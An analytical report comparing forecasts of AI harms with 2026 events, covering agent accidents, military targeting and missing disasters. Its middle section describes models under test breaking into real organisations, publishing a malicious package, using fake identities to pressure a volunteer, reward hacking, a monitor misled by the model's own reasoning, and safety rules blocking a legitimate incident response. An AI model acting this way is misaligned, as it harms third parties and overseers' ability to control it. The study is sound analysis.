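Amazon's 120,000 lost orders are the largest credible loss with a published measure. At an assumed $50 each, they would be worth $6 million, though some customers presumably ordered again later. Each order would have to be worth about $8,300 for the total to reach $1 billion. Re-editing the Swedish series would cost $2 million if it took 200 people two months at $5,000 a month each. None of these accidents is known to have killed anyone.

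Even a $1 billion accident of this kind might not count under Metaculus's negligence rule, because in most of these cases the owner had given the agent too much access or failed to watch it.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may do things their users would not authorise (Auto-GPT's documentation) | Spring 2023 | Yes |
| Agents are unreliable in practice in mid-2025, but companies use them (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Yes |
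| An agent deployment causes a public breach and dismissals in 2026 (Forrester) | October 2025 | Arguably a breach, but no known dismissals |
| Agents may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches (Experian) | For 2026 | No good evidence that they have |

*AI 2027* made the best forecast. It gave no probability for unreliable agents, so the prediction has no Brier score, but it correctly predicted when the failures would happen and that most would be trivial.

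The deadline for Forrester's prediction is 26 days away. Muse's disclosure of a home address could count as a public breach, though a breach usually involves many people's data. Dismissals are harder to check because companies rarely announce them. If "will" meant a 90% chance, Forrester's Brier score would be 0.01 if the prediction comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forrester was more clearly right about blame, since Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error" and TV4 attributed the lost season to the "human factor".

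## AI models under test that entered real systems in 2026

Most accidents with AI agents have hurt their users, but in 2026 several AI companies discovered that models in their tests had broken into the computers of outside organisations without being asked to. Many of the tests measured hacking ability, but the models were supposed to attack only simulated targets. These are some of the clearest AI malfunctions on record, because no criminal had directed the models and no customer had given them too much access.

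### Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, played a smaller part.

The tests were meant to be isolated from the internet, but OpenAI's technical report says agents reached it on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its live systems. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions during the attack,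 most of which failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face thought the agent had been fairly cautious. Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, replaced stolen credentials and announced the hack on 16 July. Its team had tried to use Anthropic's models in the response, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

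Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI "waited" those five days. That seems unfair if OpenAI's timeline is right, because the company went public a day after making the connection. A better criticism is that OpenAI missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

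The known harm was the exposure of private code and some internal data, plus the cleanup. Agents also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January. In every case Claude was playing *capture the flag*, an exercise in which a hacker retrieves a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside contractor, was connected to the internet by mistake.

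| Model | What it reached | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but kept attacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, a public library of Python software, and a security company's database | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed | PyPI removed the package within an hour |
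| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke in | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Broke in after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has examined this case less closely |

The deleted records are the clearest damage, and only Anthropic's fuller assessment from September mentions them. The malicious package probably did less harm than one would expect from the 15 systems it reached. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. However, one of them leaked the credentials that let Mythos 5 into its database.

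Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations before its July announcement, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An intrusion that neither the victim nor the developer notices will never enter an AI incident database. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### The UK test

On 28 July, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had run the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

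In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant. AISI said it had never before seen such severe deception of a real person, "unprompted, in the real world" (quoted in Liu and Gold, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*). AISI had asked the agents to hack something but not to deceive anybody, so "unprompted" applies only to the deception.

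Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with unsanctioned actions out of the 43 that used Mythos 5. Anthropic's own July review had found six break-ins in 141,006 runs:

- Mythos 5 in the UK test: 9 / 43 = 21%
- Claude models in Anthropic's review: 6 / 141,006 = about 1 in 23,500

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts, Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and most of Anthropic's runs used other exercises. Still, a gap this large suggests that test conditions matter a great deal. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

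### Meta, Google and the Australian government

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, described in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The Australian intrusions became public last but began before the attack on Hugging Face. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the main one to 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal held private information, but the agent did not access anyone's medical records, according to Smalley and Greig. OpenAI's agents also entered systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

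OpenAI found the intrusions in mid-August, while checking for other cases like Hugging Face. It notified Medicare on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had only emailed a generic government inbox. He told the public on 23 September. Six days later OpenAI apologised and promised money for cyber defences and a local response team (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Neither side seems to have published what the intrusions cost.

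### Who expected this

People who worry about advanced AI have long discussed "fire alarms", events so clear that anyone could take the danger seriously without looking foolish. One online list from around the end of 2021 included warnings from experts, enormous corporate budgets, openly malicious AI assistants and computer worms that rewrite themselves. A reader who checked it about three years later thought the expert warnings and the budgets had nearly arrived, but the malicious assistants had not. The worms come closest to what happened in 2026, though the list compared them to Stuxnet, a weapon built by governments.

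Forecasting questions about rogue AI also offer little to compare with these intrusions. The Manifold question on the subject requires a million deaths to resolve yes, so an intrusion that killed nobody doesn't count. Nobody seems to have published a probability before 2026 that a model would break into a company during a test, so there is no forecast to score.

The researchers who came closest to predicting these events were studying a more mundane problem called *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI concluded that its agents had done this. In 2016 its researchers described an AI-controlled boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In September 2024 OpenAI reported a case much more like the Hugging Face one. Its model o1 was given a hacking task whose target was not running,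 and it got the answer through a flaw in the test's own setup. Someone who read that report and expected models to become much better at hacking could have predicted the events of 2026 quite accurately.

The agents' messages to one another support OpenAI's diagnosis. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

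(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

So the agents mostly looked for help when they were stuck, which is very different from seeking freedom. Older warnings about power-seeking were still partly right. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources. Mythos 5's behaviour matched that argument, even though its goal was the trivial one of winning an exercise. To win, it needed to register an account, which required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one.

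Sceptics had treated the subject as science fiction. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison implied that the problem was too remote to work on, but eleven years later companies were notifying governments about break-ins that AI models had carried out without being told to. Ng could fairly reply that none of these models was evil. AISI wrote that deception in pursuit of a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

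The attack on Hugging Face may also count against the UK cyber centre's May 2025 forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Fourteen months after the forecast, the agents found new software flaws, broke in and took data without a person directing them. The centre was thinking of attacks by criminals and governments, so its forecast may not cover this one, but the attack fits "advanced" and "end-to-end" better than the autumn campaign against online shops.

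### A failure of alignment or a badly run test?

A model is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its developers intend and respects the limits they set. Some people see the incidents as the first serious cases of misaligned models acting outside their developers' control, while others attribute them to badly configured tests of models whose safeguards had been removed. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents would have happened without prompting, and mentions doubts about whether models are escaping on their own.

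Plenty of evidence supports the sceptical view. The testers had told most of the models to hack, turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and sometimes set impossible tasks. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. In July the company called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model.

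Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after experiments on the Mythos 5 case. The model's written reasoning had repeatedly described the internet it could see as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

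The researchers then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the attack, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the original attack every time, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

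AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said real people would be harmed. They found much the same in models from other companies, so Anthropic's training can't be the whole explanation.

Training seems to be part of why these models entered real systems. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards during training for going outside the bounds of its tasks, and that it did this more as training went on. Anthropic had left out some training exercises that reward a model for giving up on an impossible task, partly because employees found the version of Mythos 5 trained without them more usable. It now considers that a mistake.

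The Australian case is also hard to attribute to hacking tests, because the agent was assigned to research medicine spending. Anthropic found related behaviour in simulated programming work, where Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs.

On balance, misalignment is the better-supported explanation, but the testers' mistakes also mattered. Claude could not have reached those companies without the mistaken connection, and a better-behaved model would have left them alone even with it. Both were necessary for the intrusions, so people who argue over which one was *the* cause are partly arguing about whom to blame.

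How often this would happen in ordinary use is much less certain. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software its customers use. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Each company tested its own safeguards after the event, when it knew what to look for. Even so, one of Anthropic's internal monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation in that reasoning misled the monitor too.

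In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Their training may have improved, or they may be better at noticing a test. If they are better at noticing a test, the lower figures are weak evidence of how they would act when they believe the stakes are real.

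### The malfunction thresholds

These incidents come closer to meeting the causal rules of the Metaculus malfunction questions than almost anything else since 2022. The models behaved in ways their operators did not intend, and the break-ins would not have happened if the models had stayed within their tasks. A strict judge could still exclude some of the incidents under Metaculus's negligence rule, because OpenAI's staff had seen a warning and let the test continue.

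The damage is far below all of the thresholds. No deaths are known. On the generous assumption that 20 organisations were affected and each spent $10 million responding, the total across several separate events would be $200 million, a fifth of the smallest dollar threshold on Metaculus.

The incidents could still affect a forecast. A forecaster who gave the smaller Metaculus question 80% in November 2025 should normally have lowered that estimate by a few points after a year without a qualifying event. An attack on Hugging Face that nobody ordered seems like enough reason to keep it at 80%, unless the forecaster had already expected such attacks.

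## Deaths from AI-assisted military targeting

AI has had a part in many deaths in war, while the AI models that broke out of their tests killed nobody. Armed forces have used AI to help choose what to bomb in Gaza and Iran, and some of their strikes killed more than 100 people at once. If any AI harm since 2022 has reached a threshold of 100 deaths, it is probably one of these strikes. Whether they count depends on whether a death should be attributed to AI when a person ordered the attack.

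Most public warnings about AI in warfare were about weapons that attack by themselves, as Fortune (2024) noted. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both introduced drones that choose their own targets after losing contact with their pilots, according to the magazine Reason. But the best-documented deaths involve software that proposes targets for people to approve.

### From data to strike

Targeting software gathers information about people and places, such as satellite images, intercepted phone calls and databases of known military sites. It then proposes targets and may rank them or suggest a weapon. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, and a crew carries out the approved strikes.

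The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that users plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also takes in information from large language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, used Anthropic's Claude this way. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify important targets and help choose weapons.

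An error can enter at any step. The data may be out of date and list a school as the barracks it used to be. The software may misjudge good data, for example by mistaking a policeman's phone habits for a militant's. The officer reviewing the target may have too little time to check it, or may see only the data that the software used and so be unable to catch a mistake in it. A target that was correct when it was chosen may also no longer be correct if a family comes home before the bomb lands.

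The errors behind civilian deaths in AI-assisted targeting also occur without AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who found that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. Lewis warned that if AI only copies what soldiers already do, it can make the same error faster.

### Lavender and the Gospel

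The Israeli army has used at least three targeting systems in Gaza, according to reporting summarised by The Conversation. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to bomb. One former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? alerts the army when one of them returns home, often to his family.

Most public information about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. They said they did not have to check why it had marked someone, and one reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male.

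The army had allowed this after checking a sample of Lavender's choices by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list:

- People wrongly marked: 37,000 × 10% = 3,700
- Time to review everyone at 20 seconds each: 37,000 × 20 / 3,600 = about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person

The army did not bomb everyone on the list, and there is no public count of how many of the 3,700 wrongly listed people it killed. Killing 3% of them would have meant more than 100 mistaken deaths, not counting relatives and neighbours. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander.

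The army denied the central claims, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict most on how carefully people checked the list, and no outside investigator has had enough access to resolve the disagreement.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary with more testimony from Israeli intelligence officers. Reason reports that the army denied these allegations too, but opened an investigation into leaks of classified material to the film-makers. The investigation suggests that some of the material is genuine, though the army could dispute the film-makers' conclusions.

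At least one strike in Gaza killed more than 100 people. On 31 October 2023 Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and killed more than 120 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The New York Times reported in 2025 that officers had located Biari with the help of an AI tool that analysed phone calls. Without the tool, these deaths may well not have happened, since the army had struggled to find him. But the tool worked as intended, and the army carried out the strike deliberately.

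### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT cites Iranian state media's figure of 182 deaths, 168 of them children. The lowest commonly cited estimate is about 150, well above 100.

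The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary finding put the United States at fault and that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. More than 120 days after the strike, the government had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Amnesty International USA reports that a Senate committee voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. He had not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

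The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline goes well beyond the investigation's findings. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

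The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the dismantled programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year.

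AI seems mainly to have made targeting faster. Staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. It later added a feature that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target. The new feature suggests that software could have caught the mistake, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

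Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has shown that the school was among them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the strike would not have broken his company's rules whether or not Claude was used, because "a human made that final call, not Claude."

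### The Chinese ship

In the clearest AI malfunction of the war, a chatbot's mistake almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, CNN reported on 18 September 2026. Some later articles date the incident to September, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) dates it only to earlier in the year.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, so it looked as reliable as any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were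 preparing to board when officials examined the evidence more closely and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. In an article quoted by Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender wrote at the start of October that no other major outlet had verified the story. No independent confirmation seems to have appeared since.

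The basic story is probably true, because four sources gave CNN a detailed account and the government has not disputed it. But the claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. In 1993 the United States made a similar mistake without AI, when it accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the result was a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding would have been more dangerous, but several more decisions would have had to go wrong to cause a war.

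More errors of this kind seem likely. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that eight companies agreed in May to supply AI for the military's classified networks.

### Should war deaths count?

People who count the deaths in Minab as AI harms argue that AI chose the targets or sped up the choice. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) classifies the school bombing there as an AI incident on the grounds that Maven "directly contributed" to it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* covers the same strike more cautiously, with "purportedly" and "reportedly" in its title. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that officers have so little time to review targets that "mistakes will be made". Oliverio's *AI military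 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a hearing in Washington.

Others blame the people who used the software. Former military officials told Semafor that people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Matthew Petti argues in Reason that AI is a tool that helps governments do what they already wanted. Lawfare blames the Defense Department and mentions a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians. Military Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge but thought the main problem was how close the school was to the military site. Palantir and Anthropic have an obvious interest in this view, but most of its supporters don't.

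Four possible rules give different answers.

An entirely human staff could have made the same mistake at Minab, since US databases had listed the site as military for years. In 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps and databases. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error.

The best argument on the other side is that Maven may have affected when the strike happened. The children were at school because the war had started only that morning, and Iran would presumably have closed its schools by the next day. If the United States could have struck only 200 targets on the first day without Maven, and the Minab compound had not been among them, the missiles would probably have hit an empty building. But the compound might still have been among them, because Iran's navy was one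 of the president's priorities.

Lavender does not meet the malfunction test if Abraham's sources are right, because the army knew the error rate and accepted it. Maven probably doesn't either, since Palantir says finding faults in the data was not its job. However, some of Maven's users expected a warning, so the lack of one could count as unexpected behaviour on a lenient reading. The chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo clearly malfunctioned.

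Attributing deaths by **legal responsibility** assigns none to AI, because the laws of war apply to people and states. Just Security explains that the naval buildings on the same block as the school were a lawful target, so the dispute is over the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute goes further and finds it hard to argue that the people responsible did not at least accept the risk of hitting civilians. Legal responsibility is a sensible basis for deciding whom to punish but a poor measure of AI's effects, because the number of deaths attributed to AI would stay at zero even if software did everything except give the final approval.

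**Contribution to scale.** This rule counts the extra deaths caused when AI lets an army attack more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI system had produced 100 in a day. If AI leads to five times as many strikes and the error rate stays the same, four out of five deaths from mistaken strikes are extra, although nobody can identify which ones.

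The rule fits Gaza fairly well, because Abraham's sources said the army had previously approved such strikes only against senior commanders. It fits Iran less well. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, and by July their commander reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted, so Maven may have made many strikes happen sooner without increasing the total.

| Rule | Lavender's targets | Biari strike | Minab | Chinese ship |
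|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Probably, for many deaths | Possibly | Unproven | Yes, but no deaths |
| Malfunction | No | No | Probably not | Yes, but no deaths |
| Legal responsibility | No | No | No | No |
| Contribution to scale | Yes | Little | Perhaps | No |

The malfunction rule is the most useful for testing forecasts of accidents, because it excludes deaths that commanders intended or knowingly risked. The scale rule is better for judging whether AI makes war deadlier, but it requires a comparison with the number of civilians AI may have saved by making other strikes more accurate. Armies don't publish the data needed for this comparison. Lewis told O'Connor that nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse without checking the effects of operations that use AI.

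### What the forecasting questions would admit

Minab is easily large enough for several of the questions. With 156 deaths at $10 million each, it would count as $1.56 billion on Manifold's $1 billion question. The obstacles are the rules about causation:

| Question | Lavender's targets | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion (Metaculus) | No | Probably not | No |
| $1 billion in a single event (Manifold) | No | Probably not, but borderline | No |
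| 100 deaths or more within three days (Carlini) | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| 1,000 deaths blamed on an AI system (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Possibly, with better evidence | Too few deaths | No |
| 50 deaths in an "AI-driven" event (Forecasting Research Institute) | Before the survey | Large enough, but before the survey | No |

The Minab strike would probably not meet the Metaculus question's criteria, for two reasons. Maven may not have malfunctioned, and if it did, officers who relied on it without checking were arguably negligent, which would also disqualify the strike.

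Manifold's question is closer, because an unintended strike can count. US forces intended to hit the site but presumably did not intend to hit a school. But a manual process could have used the same outdated data, so the strike might not pass the question's but-for test. The creator at first planned to cancel the question for any year that had a borderline event but no clear one, and later promised to try to give a definite answer.

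Manifold's version of Carlini's question depends on who is legally or morally at fault. A strike approved by an officer would normally not count, but an officer who spends 20 seconds checking a target's sex has hardly reviewed whether he is a militant. If AI were mainly to blame for Minab, the deaths would fall in the 100 to 500 range, which the three traders gave a 14% chance.

Deaths in many separate strikes could count toward the MIT AI Risk Initiative's question on Manifold, and one trader who bet on yes linked to an article about AI weapons in Ukraine. But a yes resolution would require evidence that a particular system was to blame for 1,000 deaths, and nobody has published such evidence about Lavender.

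The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered about three months after Minab, but its answers still implied that a qualifying event by the end of 2031 was unlikely. Most of the experts were probably using a definition of "AI-driven" too strict to include Minab. Otherwise, they would presumably have expected another such strike sooner.

The Minab strike came only 103 days after the Metaculus forecast stood at 80%. If the strike is ruled to qualify, that timing would favour the forecast over a sceptic's 20% by about 7 to 1. If nothing has qualified yet, the record slightly favours the sceptic.

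## Disasters that were forecast and have not happened

A fair comparison also has to include predicted disasters that are missing from the record. Four well-known examples are deepfakes deciding the 2024 elections, a biological attack aided by AI, an AI-assisted blackout, and a market crash set off by AI trading. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, its deadline may not have come yet, or people may have heeded the warning and prevented the harm.

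### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Prevention is the hardest of these to check, because there is no disaster to record whether a precaution worked or the alarm was false. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few failures. This is the right kind of comparison, but it isn't conclusive, because those countries often used software that American companies had already repaired.

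It helps to ask forecasters in advance for two probabilities, one with precautions and one without. The MIT–Queensland survey did this. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the survey's experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with efforts to reduce the risk, and over 20% without them. If people make those efforts, only the 12% forecast can be tested, and someone would still have to decide whether the efforts matched what the experts had in mind.

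### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. People most feared a "bombshell" fake image, video or recording released within a day of the election (Michigan Public, 2024).

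Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election in 2024. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by a total of about 230,000 votes, so deepfakes would have had to switch about 115,000 voters from Kamala Harris to Trump to change the outcome. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election that December, but mainly because of a coordinated TikTok campaign and undeclared funding.

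After the US election, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Their study, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that 39 of them were not meant to deceive voters. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the deceptive content in the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

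Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they had a stake in the result. Their study also measures what fakes cost, not how many votes they changed, and WIRED's list is surely incomplete. But their main argument is convincing. If fake videos could easily swing elections, cheap fakes would have done so years earlier. They argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

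Precautions may have helped too. Twenty technology companies promised in February 2024 to fight deceptive AI content in elections, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the fake Biden recording took 20 minutes and $1 to make, but that the consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges only after the election, so the threat of prison may have deterred imitators.

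Evidence from places where American penalties had no force can help separate the two explanations. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. This suggests that the warnings were mostly wrong about 2024, although AI companies' own filters could have reduced deepfakes everywhere.

Some of the warnings were almost certain to come true. In August 2024 the digital forensics expert Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew how large the effect would be (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). Any effect would make this true, and it probably was true, since the researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

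The US midterms of November 2026 should be a better test than the 2024 elections. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* says that AI did far less in 2024 than people feared, but that its harmful effects could arrive in 2026. By 2026, campaigns were making deepfakes themselves. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a Republican advertisement with a realistic fake video of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) predicted that deepfakes would play a significant role for the first time.

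Precautions had not kept up with the tools. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose them, and an elections specialist was urging social media platforms to renew their 2024 commitments. If researchers find that deepfakes changed few votes in 2026, even though deepfake tools have improved and precautions are patchy, it will be much harder to credit precautions for the absence of a deepfake disaster in 2024. No such study seems to have appeared yet.

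### A biological attack

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest study so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. It asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either by accident or on purpose. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers under different assumptions:

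| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
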